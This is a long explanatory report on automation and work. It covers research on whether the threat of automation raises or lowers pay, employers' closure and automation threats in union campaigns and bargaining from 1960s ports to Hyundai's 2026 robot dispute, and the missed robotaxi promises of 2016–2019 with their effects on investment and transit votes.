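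An earlier version of the paper, *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023), also studied dressmakers and milliners, whose small shops lost their customers to ready-made clothes from department stores. The share of young women in the two trades fell between 1900 and 1910, before employment halved in the next decade, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024). This supports the prediction about age, but without pay data for the two trades, it can't show whether workers earned the rent.

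### Occupations that computers might take over

The 2024 version replaced the test on dressmakers with a much larger one, using the same Frey and Osborne index as Arnoud. Cavounidis and colleagues followed pay, employment and age in the 301 largest occupations in the US Current Population Survey from 2005 to 2019, leaving out the self-employed and government workers. They compared each occupation with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between occupations.

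Employment in an occupation that Frey and Osborne thought certain to be computerized grew 3.5% a year more slowly than in one they thought safe, or about 39% over the period. Weekly earnings in the occupation thought certain to be computerized grew 0.37% a year faster, or 5.3% over the period. Its workforce also aged by almost an extra year, partly because the people joining it were older.

Slower job growth could simply mean that computers were already replacing people, so Cavounidis and colleagues looked separately at 152 occupations that had grown until 2013 and had not shrunk by more than 18% since. In these occupations, too, employment grew 2.0% a year more slowly and earnings grew 0.22% a year faster. From 2013 the difference in earnings growth widened to 0.66% a year. If employers had merely wanted fewer workers, earnings should have grown more slowly.

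Part of the gain came from longer hours. In data on individual workers in the same 152 occupations after 2013, adjusting for hours cut the extra growth in earnings from 0.91% to 0.62% a year. Some of the rest could come from changes in who does the work. *Automation risk and occupational choice*, by Castex, Chow and Dechter (2024), models workers over three periods, as Cavounidis and colleagues describe it. Workers learn in the second period that one of two jobs may suffer a shock in the third, and people of different abilities respond differently. If the less able leave first, average pay in the threatened job rises even if no individual earns more. To guard against this, Cavounidis and colleagues followed people who were in the same occupation at two different survey interviews. Their pay also grew faster in threatened occupations, by about 0.25% a year over the full period, but the similar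 estimate for 2013 to 2019 was not statistically significant.

The harder problem is that the index may not measure anyone's fear of automation. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) found odd results both in machine learning researchers' judgments of 70 occupations and in the scores predicted for the rest. The researchers classed accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job involves interviewing staff and giving advice. The index put personal care aides at high risk, but their number nearly doubled between 2013 and 2018.

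Coelli and Borland also found that jobs grew more slowly over those five years in occupations the index rated as riskier, with a gap of 6.6 percentage points between the safest and the riskiest. Most of that gap disappeared once they took account of whether an occupation consisted of routine office work, routine manual work or neither. Software already in use may therefore explain much of the slower growth that Cavounidis and colleagues attribute to reluctant recruits.

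Workers who do not see a threat from automation will not ask for extra pay to face it. In a representative online survey, *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) found that people on average underestimated the automation risk of their own occupation, especially in high-risk occupations. Young people choosing a trade might see the risk more clearly than those already in one, but a survey of workers cannot show whether they do.

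The faster pay growth could also have a simpler explanation. Low-paid occupations tend to score higher on the index, so anything that raised low pay in the 2010s would look like an obsolescence rent. Many US states raised their minimum wages in those years, and unemployment fell, which usually helps the low-paid most. The analysis of individual workers controlled for each worker's state and for the year, but not for increases in a particular state's minimum wage.

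Later figures do not help much. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, followed American occupations from 2019 to 2024 and found weaker employment in those that Frey and Osborne had put at high or moderate risk than in those at low risk. Pay rose in all three groups. A rent would make pay rise faster in the riskier groups, and a general rise is not evidence of that, especially in years of high inflation.

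### Truck drivers now

Cavounidis and colleagues began with a question about today's truckers, for whom self-driving trucks have seemed "five years away" for a decade. In 2021 the American Trucking Associations, the industry's lobby, reported a historic driver shortage, large pay increases and an old workforce. This is the pattern to expect if fear of automation deters new drivers, but an employers' group might report the same thing in any year when its members want more applicants.

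A chart in NBER's summary, based on the Current Population Survey, shows that drivers' weekly earnings rose from about 5% below those of similar occupations in 2006 to slightly above them in 2022, while the number of drivers relative to those occupations fell by roughly a tenth. According to the summary, the pandemic may explain the later part of these changes. The 2024 paper omits the pay and employment results because they were judged too weak to show without misleading readers.

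The remaining evidence is about age. Cavounidis and colleagues measured how men's movement into and out of truck driving changed between 2005–06 and 2015–18, and compared this with the change in a few occupations less threatened by automation. Entry fell sharply among men aged 30 to 45 and rose among older men, except those close to retirement. Drivers aged 46 to 56 became more likely to stay. But among men aged 30 and under, entry into trucking fell barely more than entry into the other occupations, although the theory predicts that this group would be the most reluctant to enter. Most of the other occupations were managers' and supervisors' jobs, which few people enter in their early twenties, so the comparison is weakest at that age.

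Truckers seem to think that driverless trucks are far enough off to affect only the youngest drivers, and this belief may be why they took the job or stayed in it.

### Lower pay and faster growth at once

Using the same survey and the same index, Arnoud concluded that the threat of automation lowers pay, while Cavounidis and colleagues concluded that it raises pay. They disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Arnoud looked at whether people in automatable occupations earned less than similar people in other occupations, and Cavounidis and colleagues looked at whether pay in those occupations was catching up. Both findings can be true, because an occupation that pays 10% less than others and gains on them by 0.37% a year will still pay less after 25 years.

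The difference in pay levels between more and less automatable jobs is poor evidence that the threat of automation affects pay. Jobs that require little originality or persuasion score as automatable, and such jobs usually paid less long before anyone worried about computers. Pay growth within an occupation is better evidence because it leaves out that old gap, though the objection about minimum wages still applies.

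Measured pay growth also depends on the period studied. *Automation and occupational wage trends*, an OECD working paper, found that pay in highly routine American occupations fell relative to pay in other low-paid occupations between 1984 and 2015, and attributed this to shrinking union coverage. It estimates that pay in the two groups might have grown at the same rate had coverage stayed at its 1984 level. It adds that faster pay growth in automatable occupations may increasingly reduce employment in them. A strong union could therefore also produce the combination of faster pay growth and slower job growth that Cavounidis and colleagues read as a sign of dread.

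The timing of their result does not fit the threat effect well, however. In Leduc and Liu's model, the threat is strongest in booms, because robots are most attractive then. Yet pay in the threatened occupations grew fastest relative to the rest from 2013 to 2019, during a long expansion. The threat may still have held pay below what it would otherwise have been, but if so, something else raised pay by more.

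The two theories also concern different people. The threat of automation holds down the pay of workers who already have the job and would lose by leaving it, while the rent goes to people still deciding whether to take it. An employer that could pay the two groups separately might offer recruits 55.3 and squeeze the pay of its experienced staff, narrowing the gap between them. Arnoud's finding that experience adds less to pay in threatened occupations is consistent with this. But experienced workers can quit and join a competitor on a recruit's terms, so an employer can do this only where changing jobs is hard or where pay depends on skills that only one employer needs. The pay growth of people who stayed in threatened occupations is also evidence against a severe squeeze, at least across the whole economy.

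The same forecast of automation could lower pay first and raise it later. The threat can affect the next pay negotiation, while a labor shortage may take years to build up as people retire and too few replace them. An employer that talks up driverless trucks to hold down this year's raise may have to offer recruits more in five years, which would make the trucks a better investment.

### Which observations would separate the two

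The age of people joining an occupation is a better test of whether expected automation is raising pay than the average age of the workforce, which rises whenever recruitment slows, for any reason. If fear of automation is raising pay, young people should hold back while older people move in from other occupations. If it is lowering pay, it gives nobody a reason to move in, especially older workers who would give up years of experience elsewhere. On this point, the teamsters fit the higher-pay explanation, and so do today's truckers, except those under thirty.

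Under the rent, employers should also have to offer recruits more than they could get in otherwise similar jobs, whereas in Leduc and Liu's model even new hires get less. Average pay in an occupation can hide either effect because it mixes recruits with people who have been there for decades. Experiments that ask young people to choose between hypothetical occupations avoid this problem. In *Generative AI and Career Choices*, Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zoellner gave such choices to adolescents who were about to leave school, varying the risk of automation among other things. If the occupations also differ in pay, the choices show how much extra an entrant would want to accept a higher risk of automation, though only hypothetically.

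Quits among older workers can help distinguish a threat from a rent. If the machine acts as a threat, it brings an operator's pay closer to what she could earn elsewhere, so a smaller disappointment is enough to make her leave, whether she is 30 or 60. If an older worker is collecting a rent, she has more reason to stay than before. Higher quits among older workers would therefore point to a threat, and lower quits to a rent.

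A false alarm would be the cleanest test. If everyone learns that the promised machine will never work, the operator's pay should go back up. In the occupation that young people had been avoiding, recruits should return and pay should gradually fall from 55.3 to 50.

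## How have threats to move or automate work changed union organizing and bargaining?

Employers make these threats most openly to American workers who are about to vote on forming a union. The workers petition the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs the elections. If most voters choose the union, the employer must bargain with it over a first contract. The employer also campaigns in the weeks before the vote, often warning that the plant may close or move.

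Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labor researcher at Cornell University, studied how often employers threatened to close plants during union campaigns. For *We'll Close! Plant Closings, Plant-Closing Threats, Union Organizing and NAFTA* (1997), she drew random samples of 600 elections and 400 campaigns in which the union withdrew before the vote, all from 1993 to 1995 and in units of more than 50 employees. Her team mailed a questionnaire to the lead union organizer in each campaign and phoned those who reported a threat or a closing. The replies covered 376 elections, 149 withdrawals and 112 first-contract negotiations.

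Employers threatened to close all or part of the workplace in 50% of the union elections. Most of the threats were veiled, but during one campaign in Michigan, ITT Automotive parked 13 trailers of production equipment in front of the plant, with pink signs reading "Mexico Transfer Job". Unions won 33% of the elections in which employers made threats, compared with 40% of all elections, so they must have won about 47% of those without threats.

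*Raw Power* (Bronfenbrenner 2000), a summary of the report *Uneasy Terrain*, describes a second survey, which found threats in 51% of 407 union elections in 1998 and 1999. It also reports results separately for mobile industries, such as manufacturing, and industries that cannot easily move, such as health care.

| Union win rate, 1998–99 | With threats | Without threats |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile industries | 32% | 37% |
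| Less mobile industries | 46% | 58% |
| All elections | 38% | 51% |

The overall gap of 13 points exaggerates the threats' effect, because employers made them most often in industries where unions tended to lose anyway. The gap was 5 points in one group of industries and 12 in the other, averaging about 9 across all campaigns. Where employers specifically threatened to move to another country, unions won only 24% of campaigns.

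Bronfenbrenner argues that workers in mobile industries already know their jobs could move, so the possibility affects them even when no manager threatens it. That would explain why unions did so poorly in those industries without any explicit threat, and why explicit threats made less difference there. But many of these industries were also losing jobs to imports and machines, which may have discouraged workers from unionizing whatever they expected their own employer to do.

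### Did employers carry out the threats?

In the first study, 17 of the 112 workplaces where the union had won (15%) closed fully or partly. About 12% closed before the two sides had signed a first contract, and in most of those cases the employer had threatened to close. Bronfenbrenner compared the 15% with a 5% rate in earlier research and attributed the rise to NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement that made it easier to move production to Mexico.

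The second study is less clear. By the time of the 2000 summary, five employers had closed all or part of a workplace after the union won, and five more after it lost. Unions had won 44% of the elections, so closings were nearly as common after a loss as after a win. In a follow-up to the report, *Uneasy Terrain*, Bronfenbrenner (2001) traced 156 of the 193 union wins and found that 12% of those employers had closed all or part of a workplace, two thirds of them after threatening to. She did not trace the losses, so the 12% can't be compared with the rate of closings after a union lost.

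Her figures allow a rough estimate of how seriously workers should have taken the threat. If about 44% of the union wins followed a threat, as the win rates imply, then around 18% of the employers that lost the vote after making a threat went on to close at least part of their operations, compared with 7% of those that lost without making one. Most of the threats were therefore bluffs, but they did signal a higher risk of closing. An employer that already planned to close would have been more likely to say so, so the difference does not prove that the vote caused the closings.

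Employers also continued to make threats after the vote. In the first study, they threatened to close during 18% of first-contract negotiations, and unions won a contract in 40% of those, compared with 59% overall. Union negotiators said the threats made members less willing to press their demands. The bargaining model predicts this threat effect, though the surveys measured whether workers got a contract, not what it would have paid without the threats.

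### What organizers' reports can show

All the evidence above comes from the union side. Organizers who have lost an election have a reason to remember the employer's threats, and it takes judgment to decide whether a remark about "staying competitive" is a veiled threat. But Bronfenbrenner collected letters, leaflets and videos where she could, so her finding that threats were common is hard to dismiss.

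The effect of these threats on votes is harder to measure. Employers that threatened to close were also more likely to fire union activists, hire anti-union consultants and hold one-on-one meetings with staff, so those tactics probably account for some of the 9 points. But the effect could also be larger than it looks, because employers may threaten mainly when they expect to lose, and the election figures leave out drives that a threat ended before the vote or prevented from starting.

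There is even less evidence about pay. In 2000, Epstein's *Threat Effects and the Impact of Capital Mobility on Wages* was still setting out a research agenda on the question. Kenneth Scheve and Matthew Slaughter later followed British workers through the 1990s and found that those in industries with more foreign investment felt less secure in their jobs. Minsik Choi (2001) found that union members in American manufacturing earned a smaller premium over non-union workers where companies invested more abroad. But investment abroad often means that some work has already moved, so his result mixes the effect of the threat with the effect of actual moves. Alan Blinder and Alan Krueger asked Americans about their jobs to judge whether someone could do the work from another country, and found that this had no systematic effect on pay or the chance of a layoff. Their result counts against a large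 threat effect across the whole economy, but workers whose jobs could move have not necessarily heard an employer say so.

### Threat or prediction?

American law lets an employer argue against a union but not threaten to punish workers for choosing one. The Supreme Court distinguished between the two in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969). The president of one employer in the case, the Sinclair Company, a Massachusetts maker of wire products, told workers that the company was on "thin ice" financially, that a strike could close the plant, and that many of them would have trouble finding other work because of their age and limited skills. The union lost the election by seven votes to six.

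The Court held that an employer may predict the effects of unionizing only if the prediction relies on objective fact and describes "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control". An employer may also tell workers that it has already decided to close if they unionize. It makes a threat if it implies that it might act on its own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity. Sinclair's president failed this test. He had no basis for assuming a strike, because the union had not yet made any demands, and he admitted that he could not link other local closings to unions.

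During a union drive, a call center manager can tell staff that AI will take over billing calls next spring if the company has already signed the contract and will go ahead however they vote. "Vote yes and we'll bring in AI" is a threat, because buying the software is the company's own choice. It is harder to judge a manager who says that a union would push up wages until software was cheaper than people. Under *Gissel*, the manager would need evidence of what the software costs, that it can handle the calls, and what the union is likely to demand. Few forecasts about tools that do not yet work could meet that standard.

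The rule, however, covers only statements that tie a bad outcome to workers' choice of a union. A chief executive who tells investors that AI will halve the workforce has not broken it, even though employees read the same news. Once a union is in place, an employer also has more freedom to say in negotiations that it will move or automate the work unless costs come down.

Penalties are also light. In July 1994 the telephone company Sprint closed a Spanish-language marketing office in San Francisco a week before its staff were due to vote on a union. The labor board found more than 50 violations of the law, but it ordered Sprint to give the workers back pay and comparable jobs rather than reopen the office. In late 1997 a federal appeals court rejected the finding that Sprint had closed the office because of the union, citing the office's losses. Even with subpoenas and testimony, the board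 and the court disagreed about whether Sprint had carried out a threat or closed the office for ordinary business reasons.

### West Coast ports, 1960

Workers who already have a union can respond to a threat of automation by bargaining as well as by voting. In the late 1950s, shipping companies on the American Pacific coast wanted to mechanize the docks. Matson, which served Hawaii, began carrying containers from San Francisco in 1958 and installed a container crane across the bay the next year. But most cargo still crossed the docks in sacks, crates and drums, which gangs of men moved by hand or with forklifts. Union rules limited the weight of each load, set the size of the gangs, and required dockworkers to rehandle goods that truck drivers had already stacked.

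Harry Bridges, who led the longshore union, concluded that it could delay the machines but not stop them. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, the union let employers drop most of its restrictive work rules and introduce new equipment. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and a guaranteed minimum income, and promised that fully registered dockworkers would not lose their jobs to the changes. Men with the lower "B" registration got no share in the fund.

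The union sold employers something they needed before they could make full use of the machines, at a time when nobody knew how good the machines would be. Employers paid a fixed price and, by later estimates, saved several times that amount. Cargo grew so much during the Vietnam War that the fund never had to pay out the income guarantee. By 1971 containers had taken over much of the trade, and the union struck for 134 days, partly over who would pack them.

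### Screenwriters, 2023

When the Writers Guild of America began negotiating in the spring of 2023, no Hollywood studio had announced that software would write its scripts. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, could produce outlines and passable scenes, but not a screenplay that a studio would film without heavy rewriting. The guild asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts and that nobody would train it on writers' work. The studios refused and offered annual meetings about new technology instead. Writers took the refusal as a sign that the studios planned to use AI in these ways.

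After a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which AI-generated text does not count as literary material. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft, but it must disclose the source and cannot use the draft to reduce the writer's credit or pay. Otherwise, a studio could have generated a bad first draft for almost nothing and paid a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. Writers can use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require them to.

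The guild won a rule that applies no matter how much the software improves. It did not get a ban on AI in scripts, and the two sides left the question of training open, with the guild reserving the right to object. In the bargaining model, this means the employer can still use the machine but profits less from it.

### East and Gulf Coast ports, 2024–2025

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts bargained over machines that already worked elsewhere. Rotterdam had run an automated container terminal since the 1990s, and terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had followed. A few terminals in Virginia and New Jersey used semi-automated cranes to stack containers in the yard, with a remote operator handling part of the job. In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association called off national talks because, it said, a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was letting trucks through an automated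 gate without union labor.

The union struck for three days that October and went back to work with a raise of about 62% over six years. Both sides put off negotiating over automation until January 2025. The contract they then agreed on kept the existing ban on fully automated equipment and allowed employers to introduce semi-automated machines only with staffing guarantees.

The dockworkers probably won this raise from a strong bargaining position. Each day of their strike held up roughly half of the country's container traffic, and the work had to be done at those ports. The burden fell mostly on importers and port operators, who kept the older methods for longer, and the union gave up its chance to block partial automation.

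### Hyundai and the humanoid robots, 2026

In South Korea, Hyundai Motor's union responded to an announcement that set dates for automation. On January 5, 2026, Hyundai Motor Group presented a production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Atlas would start work at the group's plant in the American state of Georgia in 2028, putting parts in order for the assembly line, and would assemble components by 2030. It would take on heavier and more complex tasks as the company validated each one. The group also planned a factory that would make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). Atlas was still being tested at the time, and had recently lifted objects and car bodies in trials at the Georgia plant, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Building an Ecosystem Through Affiliate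 Collaboration*.

The union responded within three weeks, telling members in an internal letter that no robot would enter a workplace without its agreement, as ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026) reported. It objected just as strongly to Hyundai's plan to expand the Georgia plant, where the robots were also to be used. Annual capacity there was to rise from under 100,000 vehicles to more than 500,000 by 2028. The union saw this as moving Korean production abroad, according to The Korea Times' *hyundai motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). The Korea Times also cited an estimate that an Atlas would cost up to 14 million won ($9,500) a year to maintain, far less than a worker's pay, though the estimate excludes the price of the robot.

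In that year's wage talks, the union demanded guaranteed jobs and working conditions in response to AI. In June, more than 86% of its members voted to strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). Management and the union were meanwhile reviewing a fixed monthly salary for production workers, which would protect their income if automation reduced their hours (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*). The prospect of robots had opened the whole pay system to discussion two years before the first one was due to be deployed on another continent.

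Partial strikes began in July, and on August 21 the union held its first full-day walkout in ten years. Industry sources put the loss at around 55,200 vehicles (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*, 2026). Four days after the walkout, the two sides reached a deal that raised monthly base pay by 100,000 won, or 4.1%, and added a bonus of 400% of base pay plus 12.7 million won. On AI, the union got much less than it had asked for. Hyundai agreed to discuss employment when it rolls out new businesses (AsiaOne, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, 2026) and promised to share information about new technology (Lee, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, 2026). The union accepted that robotics was essential to the company's future.

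The deal also commits Hyundai to hiring 500 technical workers in 2027 and 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) reports the view that the two sides traded the pace of automation for job security. But the hiring may have had other motives, since Hyundai is rebuilding part of its Korean operations and will have to reassign many workers (홍, 2026, *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*). The 500 new jobs also don't guarantee that other workers will keep theirs. Members approved the deal with 61.55% of the votes cast (최, 2026, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*), though that was less than half of the full membership.

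There is little sign that the robots lowered this year's pay. Base pay rose by as much as it did in 2025. The bonus was smaller, but US tariffs had cut Hyundai's operating profit by 30.8% in the first quarter, which is enough to explain the difference.

### When hearing early helps

The workers in Bronfenbrenner's elections and the dockworkers of 1960 both heard that they might be replaced. The dockworkers already had a contract and could stop work together, and their employers needed their consent to change how ships were loaded. Workers voting on a union don't have these advantages yet. A worker who votes for the union despite the threat loses her job if the threat is real, while everyone in the plant benefits if it is empty. Many will therefore vote no even if they think the threat is probably empty.

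An early announcement also helps workers more when the employer still depends on them. Studios needed scripts in 2023, and no software could supply them. A longer gap between the announcement and a working machine gives a union more rounds of bargaining while it can still hurt the employer. Qantas staff had no such gap because the company announced its AI plan and job cuts together.

Hyundai's union had two years' notice and an effective strike, but still won little on robots. The strike could halt car production in Korea, but it could not prevent Hyundai from using robots in Georgia, where the union does not represent the workers. Unlike an East Coast port, a carmaker can expand in another country. Bronfenbrenner's table shows the same difference, with unions in less mobile industries winning more often even after a threat than unions in mobile industries did without one.

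These four cases are a skewed sample because they involve large unions whose disputes made the news. Workers who heard a similar announcement and quietly asked for less left no contract clause to study, and most American private-sector workers have no union. Unions that cannot get protection from employers sometimes seek it from lawmakers instead, as truck drivers' unions have done over driverless trucks.

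Hyundai's union will bargain again in 2027, when it is due to reopen its demand for bigger bonuses, a year before Atlas robots are due to start work in Georgia. If the robots then work as promised, Hyundai will be able to show the union a running factory rather than a plan, and the union will be seeking guarantees from a company that needs it less.

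## What did robotaxi promises lead investors, companies and transport planners to do?

Nobody can check Hyundai's dates for its robots until 2028, but American companies have already missed by years the dates they set for robotaxis between 2016 and 2019. Money spent in the meantime cannot have been a response to working robotaxis, because hardly any existed, though some of it was a response to real progress in the laboratory.

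### The promises and what was on the road

In August 2016 Ford announced a car with no steering wheel or pedals that would carry ride-hailing passengers in high volume in 2021. It expected to have about 30 test cars by the end of 2016, according to Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016). A month later John Zimmer predicted in *Lyft Co-Founder* that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. Claims Journal (2016) reported that Lyft was then testing cars with General Motors, and that its rival Uber was starting to carry passengers in Pittsburgh with a human backup driver.

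GM's president, Dan Ammann, told investors in November 2017 that the company would be ready for a large-scale launch of self-driving cars in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change" (The Drive, *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*). He also told them that one self-driving car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with the roughly $30,000 GM collected for an ordinary one, according to *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars* (Sage and Lienert, 2017).

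Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, went furthest, telling investors in April 2019 that "we will have more than one million robotaxis on the road" by the following year. When asked about the earnings figures on his slides, he said, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there," according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019). His record was already poor, and Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* lists his earlier predictions, including one in February 2018 that a Tesla would probably drive itself from coast to coast within six months.

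| Company and date | Promise | On the road at the time | On the road at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume driverless cars in ride services in 2021 | A few dozen test cars | A small Miami service with safety drivers |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most rides in driverless cars within five years | Test cars in San Francisco and Phoenix | Partners' cars in a few cities, with safety drivers |
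| Uber, November 2017 | Up to 24,000 Volvos for its self-driving fleet, 2019–2021 | Test cars with backup drivers | Nothing; Uber gave up the unit in 2020 |
| GM, November 2017 | Large-scale service in several cities in 2019 | Test cars in San Francisco, Detroit and the Phoenix suburbs | No public rides |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by 2022, enough for a million trips a day | A trial with volunteers near Phoenix | A few hundred cars, some without drivers |
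| Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None | None |

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, missed its numerical target but was the only one of these companies to have a driverless service by its deadline.

People with nothing to sell were also too optimistic. Danial Salman (2025), in *End of the Road?*, notes that the US National Academies predicted in 2017 that self-driving vehicles would be widespread by about now, with large effects on long-haul truckers. By his count, Waymo offered public rides in 136 of more than 40,000 American zip codes by 2024. Some contemporaries were more accurate, such as The Conference Board, a business research group, which responded to Musk in 2019 by predicting that human drivers would stay in strong demand for at least a decade.

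GM's case ended worst, as the company stopped funding robotaxi development at Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. In July 2019 Ammann, who by then ran Cruise, admitted that it would miss its launch date. Hawkins, a transport reporter at The Verge, thought the company was giving up on dates. According to Wessling (2024), in *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*, Cruise began charging passengers in San Francisco in 2022 and at its height also served Austin, Houston and Phoenix.

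On October 2, 2023, another driver's car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and she fell into the path of a Cruise car, according to the suspension order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023). The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its grounds included that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

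In December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". Waymo was by then giving more than 100,000 paid rides a week, so GM left partly because a competitor's robotaxis had succeeded.

### What works in late 2026

Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars in 14 US cities, according to a September report (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its cars averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week from April to June and had covered 271.3 million since 2020 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). In California, they gave 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state filings (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

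Waymo's service still has limits. The company kept its cars off freeways for more than two months this year, and Hubbard counted about four stops per 100 rides where a car needed help from remote staff. But Waymo reported 6 collisions per million miles in California from July to September, counting any contact. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable state data.

Tesla started in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a supervisor on board. Its fleet had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor on board by late July 2026 and more than a million by September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In December it had more than 1,300 vehicles, nearly all in Texas and Florida (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Some are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, roughly what Ford had promised for 2021. In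 its best week the fleet drove 558,000 driverless miles, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average.

Driverless trucks are further behind. Aurora, the leading American developer, went public in 2021 with a plan to start hauling freight without drivers in late 2023. Its first driverless trucks ran between Dallas and Houston in 2025, though it soon put observers back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles and the carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks that use its system. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, with the trucks due in 2027 and 2028. Aurora's trucks now work on some highways in the American Southwest, but the business isn't profitable yet. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (CFi.CN, 2026) reported that Aurora took in $2 million from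 April to June, lost $270 million, and plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

### Where the money went

The big companies moved within months of one another. In 2016 GM put $500 million into Lyft and bought Cruise for more than $1 billion, according to Fortune (2017). Toyota became Uber's partner that May, and in August Ford announced plans for a self-driving car for ride-share fleets in 2021. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* reported that nearly three dozen companies were developing self-driving cars, with BMW and Volvo also aiming for 2021. Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, said "we're not in a race to be first", but *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021* (Sage and Lienert, 2016) noted that he was raising spending in areas where rivals had already made inroads. Six months after its announcement, Ford committed $1 billion to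 a startup called Argo AI.

Early robotaxi announcements seem to have drawn competitors in, rather than keeping them out as in the vaporware models, probably because each carmaker feared that a rival would own the whole market. But the timing alone can't prove that carmakers were copying each other, because they all had the same reasons to start. Software had become much better at recognizing images since 2012, and borrowing was cheap.

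In May 2018 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise, and GM added $1.1 billion. GM's shares rose about 13% that day, adding roughly $7 billion to its market value, twice what the two had committed. But $1.35 billion of SoftBank's money depended on Cruise's cars being ready for commercial use, and in 2022 SoftBank sold its stake to GM without having paid that part.

Tesla's shares fell 3.9% on the day of Musk's promise, and Fortune (2019) concluded that investors were skeptical. The drop is weak evidence of that, because a video of a parked Tesla catching fire in Shanghai was spreading at the same time. Within two weeks Tesla had raised about $2.7 billion by selling shares and bonds, and Musk had reportedly told investors that self-driving would make it a $500 billion company. Tesla passed that value in late 2020, when it still had no robotaxis, technology shares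 were booming and its car sales were rising fast. Some of the gain surely came from bets on self-driving, but nobody can say how much.

Morgan Stanley valued Waymo at $175 billion in 2018, when the company was still testing its service with volunteers, and cut the figure to $105 billion a year later because the service was rolling out so slowly. In February 2026, when Waymo had robotaxis in several cities, investors put money in at a valuation of $126 billion.

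Most of the other programs ended in losses. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and in 2020 Uber handed its unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Lyft sold its unit to Toyota for $550 million in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. From 2016, Cruise lost more than $10 billion on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

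Uber now plans to offer other companies' robotaxis in its app. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) reported that Uber began testing cars from Nuro and Lucid without safety drivers in November 2026, and that the public launch has slipped from 2026 to early 2027.

### Driverless cars in arguments about public transport

Some opponents of new railways argued that self-driving cars would make them obsolete before they opened. In 2014 Jeff Brandes, a Florida state senator who had sponsored a law on autonomous vehicles, compared the planners of a light-rail line near Tampa to people designing the Pony Express in the age of the telegraph. Randal O'Toole of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same argument nationally. In July 2018 Emily Badger of The New York Times reported the same argument in Indianapolis, Detroit and Nashville, and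 quoted a venture capitalist, Frank Chen, pleading with cities not to build light rail.

Nashville is the case people cite most. In May 2018 its voters rejected a $5.4 billion plan for light rail, rapid buses and a downtown tunnel by 64% to 36%. The prospect of driverless cars would have decided the result only if it changed the minds of 14% of the voters, about one in seven. Voters had plenty of other reasons to vote no. The plan needed several tax increases, the mayor who championed it had resigned in a scandal two months earlier, and Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the Koch brothers, ran a phone and door-to-door campaign against the plan that focused on its cost. There is no good estimate of how many voters cared about driverless cars.

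Other votes don't show a consistent effect either. Voters rejected the line near Tampa by 62% to 38%. Indianapolis approved a transit tax in 2016 with about 59% of the vote. A transit tax in the Detroit region failed the same day by roughly one percentage point, so if the argument changed any of these results, it was probably that one. In August 2019, about 63% of voters in Phoenix, whose suburbs already had Waymo's cars, rejected a proposal to stop building light rail.

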